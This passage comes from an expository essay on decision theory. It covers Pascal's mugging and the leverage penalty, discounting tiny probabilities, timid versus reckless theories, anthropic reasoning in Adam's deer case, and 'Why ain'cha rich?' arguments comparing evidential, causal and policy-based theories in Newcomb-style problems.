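which is about R/n if n is much larger than R. The expected number of people you save by paying is then about n × R/n, or simply R.

Imagine that the man opens a gap in the sky, edged with blue fire. If you would have said that morning that the chance of seeing this was less than one in a billion, R is at least a billion. Your five dollars will then save about a billion people in expectation, whether he promises to save a trillion or a googolplex. He gains nothing by naming a larger number, just as a bigger prize doesn't make the lottery ticket more valuable if the rate of false tips rises with it.

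The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. Before he offers any evidence, R is 1, so paying him five dollars saves one person in expectation, which is a good deal. Offering him a cent to save only n/500 people would be a better one, since that also saves one person in expectation. The total is also still infinite, because every possible value of n adds another expected life. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, so that the contributions shrink and the total should be finite.

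But he worries that such a prior would prevent someone from believing very strong evidence. He generously estimates that a century of sensory experience could not provide a likelihood ratio above 1 followed by 10²⁶ zeros, while a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. So even if the man rearranged the planets and showed you the program that runs the universe, you would remain practically certain that he could not save a googolplex people.

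The same prior could also make us reject well-supported physics. In Yudkowsky's example, a physicist finds simple equations that exactly fit all the telescope data on dark energy. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. If they are true, we could affect all those people, since we could prevent their creation by destroying ourselves first. The penalty therefore requires us to reject the equations. The number of people a theory would let us help seems a very bad reason to think it false.

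The effect on behaviour is less extreme. After seeing the gap in the sky, someone who applies the penalty will pay the five dollars, and she would pay more if the evidence were stronger. But she pays while remaining almost certain that it will do no good, and Yudkowsky finds this suspicious. He would rather admit that his prior had been wrong. If he had given something a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then got ten-billion-to-one evidence for it, he would question both the strength of the evidence and the reasoning behind the original figure, rather than calmly move to 10⁻⁹⁰. He accepts that this is formally incoherent, but thinks it is reasonable for someone who can't work out everything her beliefs imply.

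At less extreme scales, ordinary evidence can easily overcome the penalty. Suppose the future could contain 10⁸⁰ lives, and what happens to them depends on the hundred billion or so people who live on Earth before some crucial point. Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being one of those people at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and your eyes send your brain around a million bits a second.

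The penalty has other weaknesses. It depends on the number of people affected, so the mugger could avoid it by offering to give one person a pleasure n times as intense as any ordinary one, or by threatening to keep only you in pain for n years. It also seems to allow a bystander who overhears the offer to believe the man when you could not, because she has no power over the n people, even though you both have the same evidence. A defender could say that anyone who meets a man with such power is in a rare position too, but then the penalty would have to apply to people with no leverage.

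Hanson's reasoning treats you as a random member of the population, as the self-sampling assumption does. If the population means everyone who will ever actually exist, the leverage penalty may imply that Adam will get his deer. Once he has made his plan, he will be responsible for the existence of two billion people if the deer doesn't come, and the penalty makes that outcome about a billion times less probable. Using SIA to deny that Adam has any evidence for the deer cancels the leverage penalty in the same way. Yudkowsky worried that his own proposal might have strange implications for problems about observers.

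### Fraud, hallucination and Boltzmann brains

Other explanations of the evidence limit how strong it can be. Suppose that a claim has a prior probability p, and that a hoax which would produce exactly the same evidence has a prior probability h. However impressive the evidence looks, your credence in the claim can't rise above

p / (p + h)

until you find something that the hoax would not have produced. If there is one chance in a million that someone is playing an elaborate trick on you about the lottery ticket, you can't be more than about 1 percent confident of winning. More documents and more witnesses won't help if the trickster could have arranged them too.

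You would have to consider whether the gap in the sky was a projection, a dream or the effect of a drug in your drink. People hallucinate, so a likelihood ratio (R) of a billion may be far too high. If the probability of seeing such a gap without any Matrix-like powers at work is one in a million, R is only about a million. With the leverage penalty, the expected number of people saved also falls from about a billion to about a million, which would still be worth five dollars.

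One argument uses a very improbable rival explanation to show that your prior for the mugger's claim can't be as low as one in a googolplex. A Boltzmann brain is an imagined brain that forms by chance from randomly moving particles, complete with false memories. Suppose the mugger takes you through a portal and spends several days saving people in other dimensions, as he promised. If you would then think it more likely that he was telling the truth than that you were a Boltzmann brain imagining it all, your prior in his claim must have been higher than

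P(you are a Boltzmann brain) × P(it has these experiences)

The first factor is very roughly one in e to the power 10⁶⁶, and the second is about one in 2 to the power 10¹². Their product is about one in a number with 4 × 10⁶⁵ digits. That is still vastly larger than one in a googolplex, a number with 10¹⁰⁰ digits. Without a further penalty, you should have paid him at the start.

This argument seems to support only part of its conclusion. A few days of adventures could convince you that the man can travel between dimensions and rescues people, but you could never count a googolplex of them, so you could believe in his powers and still reject the number. Yudkowsky also refuses to revise a prior because of evidence he is only asked to imagine. He admits that if he made enough confident statements, many would be wrong, but he can't raise the probability of every outlandish hypothesis for that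 reason, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simpler policy is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) trace this idea to a letter the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton, one of its recent defenders, argues that because you live only once, you have good reason to avoid a choice that will probably make your life go badly, even if its expected value is high.

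The threshold has odd effects on what you will pay for a lottery ticket. If you set it at 1 in 10,000, you will refuse to pay a dollar for the ticket, even though it is worth $100 after the tip. You will also pay up to about $1,000 for a ticket whose probability of winning is just above the threshold, and nothing for one just below it.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes a worse result of ignoring small chances. An asteroid is about to end all life on Earth, and a billion people can each make a sacrifice that has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If they all act, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. But if everyone ignores chances below one in a hundred million, nobody will act.

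As Beckstead and Thomas point out, the rule also depends on how finely you describe the outcomes. You could regard ten more years of happy life as one outcome with a probability of one half, or as a vast number of slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold. On the second description, you would ignore all of those lives. Beckstead and Thomas therefore formulate a better version, tail discounting, in which you set aside only the improbable outcomes at the extremes. A payoff is in the upper tail if the probability of getting that much or more is below the threshold. You compare options by their expected value outside the tails, and use the tails only to break ties.

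You could also restrict the rule to probabilities that are little more than guesses. The people facing the asteroid know their chances, whereas nobody can say whether the probability that the mugger is honest is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻³⁰. If your evidence is too coarse to distinguish the two, you may have no rational way to use either figure. The restricted rule wouldn't apply to the asteroid, and it seems a natural response to the mugger.

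This argument gives less support to ignoring the lottery tip, because you know the chance that any particular number will come up and have to guess only the false-tip rate. If you can't tell whether the stranger would recommend one losing ticket in ten or one in a thousand, you can't tell whether the ticket is worth $1 or $100, but you have no reason to treat it as worthless.

### Timid and reckless theories

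Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty remains even if nobody doubts the probabilities. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of giving you ten years. He keeps making offers, and each new ticket multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

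| Exchanges you accept | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Every exchange looks like an improvement, but if you accept all 50,000 you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of the value of such prospects must have at least one of these features:

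- It is timid, meaning that it sometimes permits you to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability.
- It is reckless, meaning that it recommends giving up any sure payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- It is non-transitive, meaning that one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

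"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" concentrates on timidity and recklessness. If you maximise expected value and put no upper limit on the value of finite payoffs, you are reckless. Setting a limit makes you timid, and so does tail discounting. The leverage penalty doesn't avoid the problem, because it changes your beliefs about the mugger but not how you rank prospects whose probabilities you already accept. In the paper's example, a devil offers you a series of tickets, each with a slightly lower chance of a much larger payoff. You might well distrust him, but you would still need a view about what the tickets would be worth if he were honest.

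Suppose you have a 0.1 probability of saving 1,000 people. A timid theory might imply that this is no worse than a 0.099 probability of saving any number of people. Now suppose that the rescue, when it works, saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the rest of the time. That is surely better. At the next step the numbers become 100,000 and 998, and they continue to change in the same way. After a thousand steps, you have a 0.099 probability of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and otherwise you save nobody. If every step was an improvement, the last prospect is better than the first, and the timid theory is wrong.

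Timidity can also make your choice depend on events that you can't affect. Suppose you have two options, where N is much larger than n, and p is much larger than q:

| | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | n people live | n people live | nobody lives |
| Second option | N + n people live | nobody lives | nobody lives |

The second option has a slightly lower probability of a much larger payoff, so in at least one case like this a timid theory will not prefer it. But as Francis explains in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, the n people who live with probability p under both options might be in a distant galaxy, where someone else may rescue them. You can't influence that, so you are choosing between a small chance q of saving n people and a larger chance p of saving N people. The second option is obviously better if the distant rescuer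 does nothing, and it is hard to see why his efforts should change that.

Infinite values create problems for reckless theories. A reckless agent will give up any number of good years for a tiny chance of a large enough number, so she should also give them up for a tiny chance of infinitely many. The St. Petersburg gamble leads to a related paradox. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and you get 2ᵏ years of life if it has landed heads k times. The probability of exactly k heads is 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, so each possible result adds half a year to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A reckless agent should prefer this gamble to any finite number of years, including every result the gamble could produce.

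You can't easily avoid recklessness by being unsure which theory is right. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if you use expected utility to handle your uncertainty about value, even a small credence in a reckless theory will make you reckless.

### How sure Adam could be of his situation

Doubts about evidence also apply to cases with no informant and no astronomical promise. Adam has to be sure that his descendants would number in the billions. UN++, the world government that resolves to enlarge humanity if gamma ray bursts happen, has to be sure that it will never abandon the plan and that no aliens live in some remote part of the universe. Ćirković has suggested that such "coherence gaps" make the consequences of SSA less troubling. Bostrom replies that more realistic assumptions would shrink the changes in probability but would not remove them.

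A calculation supports both of them. Let d be Adam's probability that the human population will stay at two even if he makes the plan and no deer comes, perhaps because he has misunderstood how reproduction works. The likelihood ratio in favour of the deer is then no longer a billion but

1 / (d + (1 − d)/1,000,000,000)

which is close to 1/d unless d is extremely small.

| Adam's doubt, d | His credence in the deer if he makes the plan |
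|---|---|
| None | 0.99999 |
| 1 in a million | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.0002 |

Adam should think the deer more likely than not only if he is surer that he has understood his situation than he is, on ordinary grounds, that no deer will come. If he has a 1 percent doubt about his situation, he should be 99 percent confident that he will have to go hunting, but he should still consider the deer about a hundred times more likely than it would be without the plan. Even if he thinks there is only an even chance that he has understood his situation, the plan doubles the probability of a deer. Doubt therefore weakens the connection between his intentions and the deer but does not make it less strange.

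A 1 percent doubt also makes the plan much less attractive, because Adam should then expect to have to carry out his threat to have a child. When he had no doubts, he could make the threat and be almost certain that he would never have to carry it out.

UN++ needs even greater certainty, because the ordinary probability that none of the ten bursts will happen is only 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the government will collapse and leave humanity at its present total, whether or not any bursts happen. UN++'s credence that no burst will happen then falls from about 0.91 to about 10⁻⁸.

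Bostrom suggests that the people involved could spend a long time checking their assumptions and collect several independent kinds of evidence. Three independent checks, each with a 1 percent chance of wrongly confirming a false assumption, would all do so only one time in a million. But if Adam were dreaming or a powerful deceiver were misleading him, all three could be wrong at once. To get d down to one in a million, he would have to put the chance of anything like this at one in a million or less, and no number of similar checks could make him that confident.

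### Whether anyone should believe they face Newcomb's problem

Some philosophers extend this scepticism to predictors. J. L. Mackie thought that Newcomb's problem, understood as its supporters intend, could never arise. José Luis Bermúdez argues that none of the supposed real-life examples is a true Newcomb problem, often because the tickle defence applies to anyone who knows her own probabilities and preferences well enough to face the dilemma.

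A more general argument is that you can't rationally believe you are in Newcomb's problem. Before you choose, you know neither the prediction nor your choice, so you can expect them to match only if you believe that some mechanism connects them. If the mechanism determines your choice regardless of how you reason about the boxes, you have no decision to make. If your choice does depend on your reasoning, you supposedly can't know in advance that the prediction will match it. On this view, you should give up that belief, whatever evidence supports it, and take both boxes.

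The last step of this argument seems mistaken. A predictor could succeed by working out how you will reason, and you could know how often she succeeds with people like you without knowing what you will decide. If a waiter correctly guesses nine orders out of ten, his customers still choose their meals. EDT also doesn't require you to be certain that the prediction will match your choice.

Someone who has watched a predictor get 990 choices out of 1,000 right would need a very good reason to deny that she faces Newcomb's problem. Repeated bets would test Satan's tip in the Chewcomb problem in the same way. You can't run such a test in the raffle, but if you follow EDT, a likelihood ratio of about five is enough to make the river path worth an hour of your time. Your doubts about your friend's tip would therefore be a reason to take the road only if you thought the tip was almost worthless.

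## What happens to everyone who reasons this way

One way to compare the theories is to imagine many people in the same position, all acting on their evidence, and count what they get. Ten thousand people are enough for the main cases.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent accurate predictor, about 9,900 of 10,000 one-boxers get $1,000,000 and about 100 get nothing. Of 10,000 two-boxers, about 100 get $1,001,000 and the rest get $1,000.

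Satan's tip about the fair coin works just as well. If 10,000 people who hear it bet on tails, about 9,900 win $50 each. If they bet on heads instead, only about 100 win $100 each.

In the blackmail case, every homeowner who actually pays is free of termites. But if all 10,000 homeowners would pay on receiving the letter, the group as a whole loses $9.99 million to the blackmailer, on top of the $10 million that termites cost it whether or not they would pay.

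If ten thousand couples tried Adam's plan in separate worlds, about one would see a deer. The rest would have to carry out the threat and start a population of billions.

| Case | 10,000 people who act on the evidence | 10,000 people who don't | EDT | CDT | Policy-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | gain $9.9 billion | gain $110 million | take one box | take both | take one box |
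| Satan's coin | gain $495,000 | gain $10,000 | bet on tails | bet on tails, if you expect to bet | bet on tails |
| Blackmail letter | lose $19.99 million | lose $10 million | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Lazy Adam | about 1 deer | about 1 deer | make the plan, if SSA is right | go hunting | go hunting |

The last column assumes that Adam cares only about his dinner. For the coin, it uses updateless EDT, because FDT gives no clear answer unless we specify whether the coin depends on the bettor's decision.

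Only the policy-based theory gets the better result in every row. This is weak support for it, because it chooses rules by much the same count as the table uses. EDT does badly with the letter and CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem, but supporters of each theory have reasons to think the count is misleading in the case where their theory does badly.

### Adam and the outside observer

The count for Adam reflects the point of view of someone outside his world. Bostrom imagines such an observer, who knows every impersonal fact that Adam knows but can't truthfully think "I am Adam", so she gives the deer only its ordinary probability. If she bet a dollar at even odds against each of the ten thousand Adams, she would expect to win 9,999 of the bets.

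Bostrom allows that such an observer may be impossible, presumably because any intelligent onlooker would also belong to the class of all observers. This makes little difference to the calculation. If Adam knew that one onlooker existed, the likelihood ratio in favour of the deer would fall from a billion to about 670 million, and he would still be almost certain that the deer would appear.

Bostrom denies that misleading Adam makes SSA unreliable. Any rule for reasoning with probabilities will mislead some people in unusual circumstances, and few circumstances are as unusual as being one of the first two humans. He compares Adam to the ten prisoners in the Dungeon whose cells are red on the outside. If all hundred bet on blue, ninety win, whereas only about fifty would win if they bet at random. The ten in red cells lose even though they reasoned as well as the others.

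This comparison is less reassuring than it looks. A prisoner in a red cell knows nothing that distinguishes him from a prisoner in a blue one, so we can fairly judge his rule by how all hundred prisoners do. But Adam knows that he is one of the first two humans, and Bostrom concedes that this extra information makes the overall effect of the rule harder to assess. Adam's descendants, if he has any, will be right about the deer, but only because they know they would not exist if it had come. They don't need SSA to work that out, so their success doesn't support SSA. If we count only the people who use SSA to predict a deer, we again find that one couple in ten thousand is right.

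A better reply for a defender of SSA is that ten thousand couples are not in Adam's position. Adam expects a deer because he believes that he and Eve are the only observers so far, anywhere. If the other couples really exist, even in separate worlds, they and their descendants all belong to the class of all observers. Nearly all the couples will see no deer and will have descendants, so there will be about 20 trillion other people whether or not a deer appears outside Adam's cave. The likelihood ratio in favour of the deer then falls to about 1.0001, and Adam's credence in it returns to about one in 10,000. All ten thousand Adams should expect to go hunting, and all but about one will be right.

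Very few couples are enough to produce this effect. The figures below hold if every couple makes the plan and each Adam knows how many couples there are.

| Couples who exist | Each Adam's credence in his own deer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99999 |
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00013 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 |

Under SSA, if there are two couples, each Adam should still expect a deer at both caves, because only then does the total number of observers stay tiny. With four couples, the effect almost disappears. SSA therefore stops making its strange prediction before anyone could collect statistics on it.

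A critic could answer that she meant ten thousand possible worlds, only one of which is real. But she gets one deer in ten thousand only if she weights those worlds by the ordinary chance of a deer, and her disagreement with the defender of SSA is about whether Adam should do that.

The defender's reply also depends on the size of the threat. If each of the ten thousand couples threatened to produce a population well above 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, SSA would again imply that every Adam should expect his deer. They would be nearly certain that ten thousand deer would appear, where ordinary reasoning predicts one. Someone who uses the larger reference class to defend SSA has to accept this result too.

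### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Both sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem agree that one-boxers end up richer. The main argument for one-boxing, according to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, is that it has a foreseeably better return. One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, "there were no millions to be had". He says that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrational people, to avoid suggesting that their choice causes the reward. A causalist therefore sorts the same 20,000 people by what was already in the opaque box before comparing them:

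| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 9,900 people get $1,000,000 | 100 people get $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 100 people get nothing | 9,900 people get $1,000 |

In each row, the two-boxers are $1,000 better off than the one-boxers, but the one-boxers are richer overall because most of them had a full box in front of them.

Lewis would have liked everyone to agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He reluctantly concluded that an evidentialist can consistently deny this, and he called the dispute a standoff. Suppose a predictor reliably leaves a million for people he thinks will make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. EDT recommends any act that reliably goes with a large enough reward, so if the irrational choice were taking one box, the million would make it rational according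 to EDT. The same is true of taking both boxes, so the case is contradictory.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells illustrates the causalist reply by replacing the predictor with someone who looks at people's eyes and puts the million in the box if they are blue. If blue-eyed people take one box and green-eyed people take both, the one-boxers get much richer. But they are richer because of their eye color, and each of them would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells thinks the same is true if the predictor scans brains for some property that one-boxers usually have. We can treat wealth as a sign of rationality only in a case where everyone has the same opportunities, and he offers one that counts against EDT.

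In Wells's case, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor who knows what is in the box and foresees your choice then sets a light. He turns it on if the box holds the cheque and he expects you to take it for free, and off if it holds the invoice and he expects you to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to set the light. You may look at the light before choosing, but if you want to choose without looking you have to pay a $2,000 fee. If the predictor never makes a mistake, EDT gives the two options these values, before any fee:

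| What you know about the light | Take the box for free | Pay $3,000 for it |
|---|---|---|
| It is on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| It is off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |
| Nothing | $1,000 | −$2,000 |

For example, if the light is on and you pay, the predictor expected you to pay and would have turned the light off if the box had held the invoice. So paying is evidence that you have the cheque. A follower of EDT who looks at the light will pay for the box whatever she sees. If she realises this in advance, she prefers to pay the $2,000 fee and then take the box for free. Given the same mixture of cheques and invoices, ten thousand evidentialists lose about $10 million between them, while ten thousand causalists, who look and take the box for free, gain about $10 million.

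Arif Ahmed replies, in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, that Wells has not described a decision problem in which this is true. Ahmed finds four decision problems that the example could describe, and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them. Weatherson (2024) explains the complaint in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. When the two groups decide whether to look, they are not in the same position, because they have different evidence about what they will do afterwards. Weatherson doubts that this complaint is fair, because one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what is in front of them, so it would undermine the original argument against CDT too.

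Frank Arntzenius had earlier offered another case meant to show that EDT does predictably worse. Ahmed and Price raise two objections to it in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2011), and Wells agrees that the case fails.

### Whose information fixes the success rate

When an argument appeals to a foreseeably better return, it matters who is supposed to foresee it. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a conversation between Erica, who follows EDT, and Chloe, who follows CDT. Both had played a game with two transparent boxes and found the first one empty. Fred played the same game, saw a million dollars in the first box and $1,000 in the other, and took only the million. Erica and Chloe agree that he made a mistake by leaving the $1,000, although he ended up richer than Erica. Erica explains that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice. She thinks wealth is a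 sign of rationality only when we compare people who know the same things.

Chloe's side appeals to a better-informed friend, who can see into the opaque box and would advise taking both boxes whatever he saw. An evidentialist might be swayed by how much she would pay to avoid learning what that friend knows. In another of Wells's cases, the predictor is 90 percent accurate and you may look into the opaque box before choosing. If you look, EDT will recommend taking both boxes whatever you see, and the predictor has probably foreseen this. EDT therefore recommends paying up to $799,000 not to look. Still, if the fee is small, ten thousand evidentialists who pay it will again end up much richer than ten thousand causalists who look. An evidentialist who cares only about that comparison need not be embarrassed by paying the fee.

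Someone who trusts the outside observer should ask whether the observer lacks relevant information. In Satan's game, a bystander who knows only that the coin is fair will expect half the bets on tails to win, but the bettor who has heard the tip knows better. To convince a critic of SSA that Adam also knows better than the observer, you would have to show that his being Adam is evidence about deer, just as the tip is evidence about the coin. Deer statistics can't show this, because Adam's special evidence disappears when there are enough couples to count. The case would have to rest on a general argument for SSA, such as its use in cosmology. A defender of SSA might abandon it if she became convinced that cosmologists could manage with another rule.

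### Counting from before or after the evidence arrives

In Newcomb's problem you get no further evidence before you choose, so it doesn't matter when you start counting people's outcomes. It does matter for the blackmail letter, because payers do better than refusers among people who have received the letter but worse among all homeowners.

Weatherson describes a game in which a follower of EDT makes a sensible choice after seeing her evidence but does badly on average. You see the result of a fair coin toss and say "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted your strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. You get these points:

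| Coin and choice | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, Down | 44 | 0 |

If the coin lands heads, everyone says Up. If it lands tails, an evidentialist reasons that the demon has foreseen her strategy. If she says Down only on tails, he will guess correctly and she will get 44. If she always says Up, he will have to guess at random and she will get 34 on average. So she says Down. But the demon can also tell from her strategy when the coin has landed heads, so she gets 40 on heads and averages 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends saying Up on tails too, so the demon always has to guess at random and its followers average 127.

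Weatherson concludes that an evidentialist can't consistently use success rates to argue for her theory, since its advice here doesn't depend on them. He doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better. If the prize of 400 were less than 60 instead, the evidentialists would have the higher average, but neither theory's advice on tails would change, because by then nobody can win that prize. A policy theorist can use success rates as an argument, because she chooses her strategy before the toss. She will always say Up if the prize is above 60, but will copy the evidentialist if it is lower.

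If someone's way of responding to evidence determined whether she would get it, she should reconsider counting only from the moment it arrives. The letter is such a case, and an evidentialist persuaded by this point could choose her policy in advance and still follow EDT in other respects. Someone who counts from before the evidence arrives has to consider situations in which her rule has already failed and she will never use it again, as in MacAskill's case of the visible bomb. Weatherson thinks cases like this, in which the agent knows that a generally reliable predictor has made a mistake, are good arguments against policy-based theories. But no count will change the mind of a policy theorist who is willing to be the one person in a trillion trillion who burns.

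### Credit for success that the act did not cause

The essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* rejects comparisons like the one with blue eyes. A being that rewarded a gene, or one particular way of thinking, would give some people an advantage whatever they chose. Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone he expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. According to the essay, a rational person never envies someone else's mere choice, because she could make the same choice herself.

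The essay quotes James Joyce's answer to this, in which Rachel, a two-boxer, admits she would like to be more like Irene, a one-boxer, and wishes she had been offered what Irene was offered. Rachel can't get Irene's million by copying Irene's choice now, because the predictor has already decided what type of person Rachel is.

Chloe similarly holds that rational people create wealth but need not end up with more of it. She applies this even to a game in which her choice leaves her poorer and she can't cite a guaranteed $1,000. One envelope always contains $20. The other contains $100 if a 90 percent accurate predictor expected you to take the $20, and otherwise nothing. People who take the $20 leave an average of $90 in the other envelope, so they could have had $70 more. People who take the other envelope get $10 on average and could have had only $10 more by taking the $20. Chloe recommends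 the second envelope because people who take it miss out on less. Ten thousand people who follow her get about $100,000 between them, and ten thousand who follow Erica get $200,000. If you find Chloe's advice absurd, you probably think a person deserves some credit for success that her act indicates but doesn't cause.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, deny that one-boxers waste anything. They argue that if the predictor's success is no accident, he must be detecting something in a player's psychology that also leads to her choice. A rational player's choice fits the rest of her psychology, so if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, she would have been a different sort of person and the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. They compare this to a golf swing. The follow-through happens after the ball has gone, but a golfer who plans to stop as soon as she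 hits the ball will hit it badly. A causalist can agree about golf, where the plan affects the stroke, and still insist that a player whose opaque box is already full loses $1,000 by leaving the other box.

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts a common view of Frankfurt cases can't also give the causalist reply that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something for her own reasons, but someone was ready to make her do it if she had shown signs of choosing otherwise. Many philosophers conclude that she had no opportunity to do anything else. To keep their reply, causalists have to say that she did have certain opportunities that she is usually said to lack.

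A causalist could also be persuaded by Price's test with a random device, if the people the device assigned to one box still got the million. An evidentialist might be persuaded by cases where acting on good news leaves the whole group no better off, such as Adam's plan or paying for a less alarming light in the Torture case.

Counting can't settle the raffle in the same way. Most people who get a tip as good as your friend's and walk by the river win, and almost nobody who gets such a tip and takes the road wins. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist can point to a hundred actual two-boxers who found the million and kept the extra $1,000. Here she can point to almost nobody who took the road and still won, so her claim that the winners wasted an hour depends entirely on what would have happened if they had taken the road.
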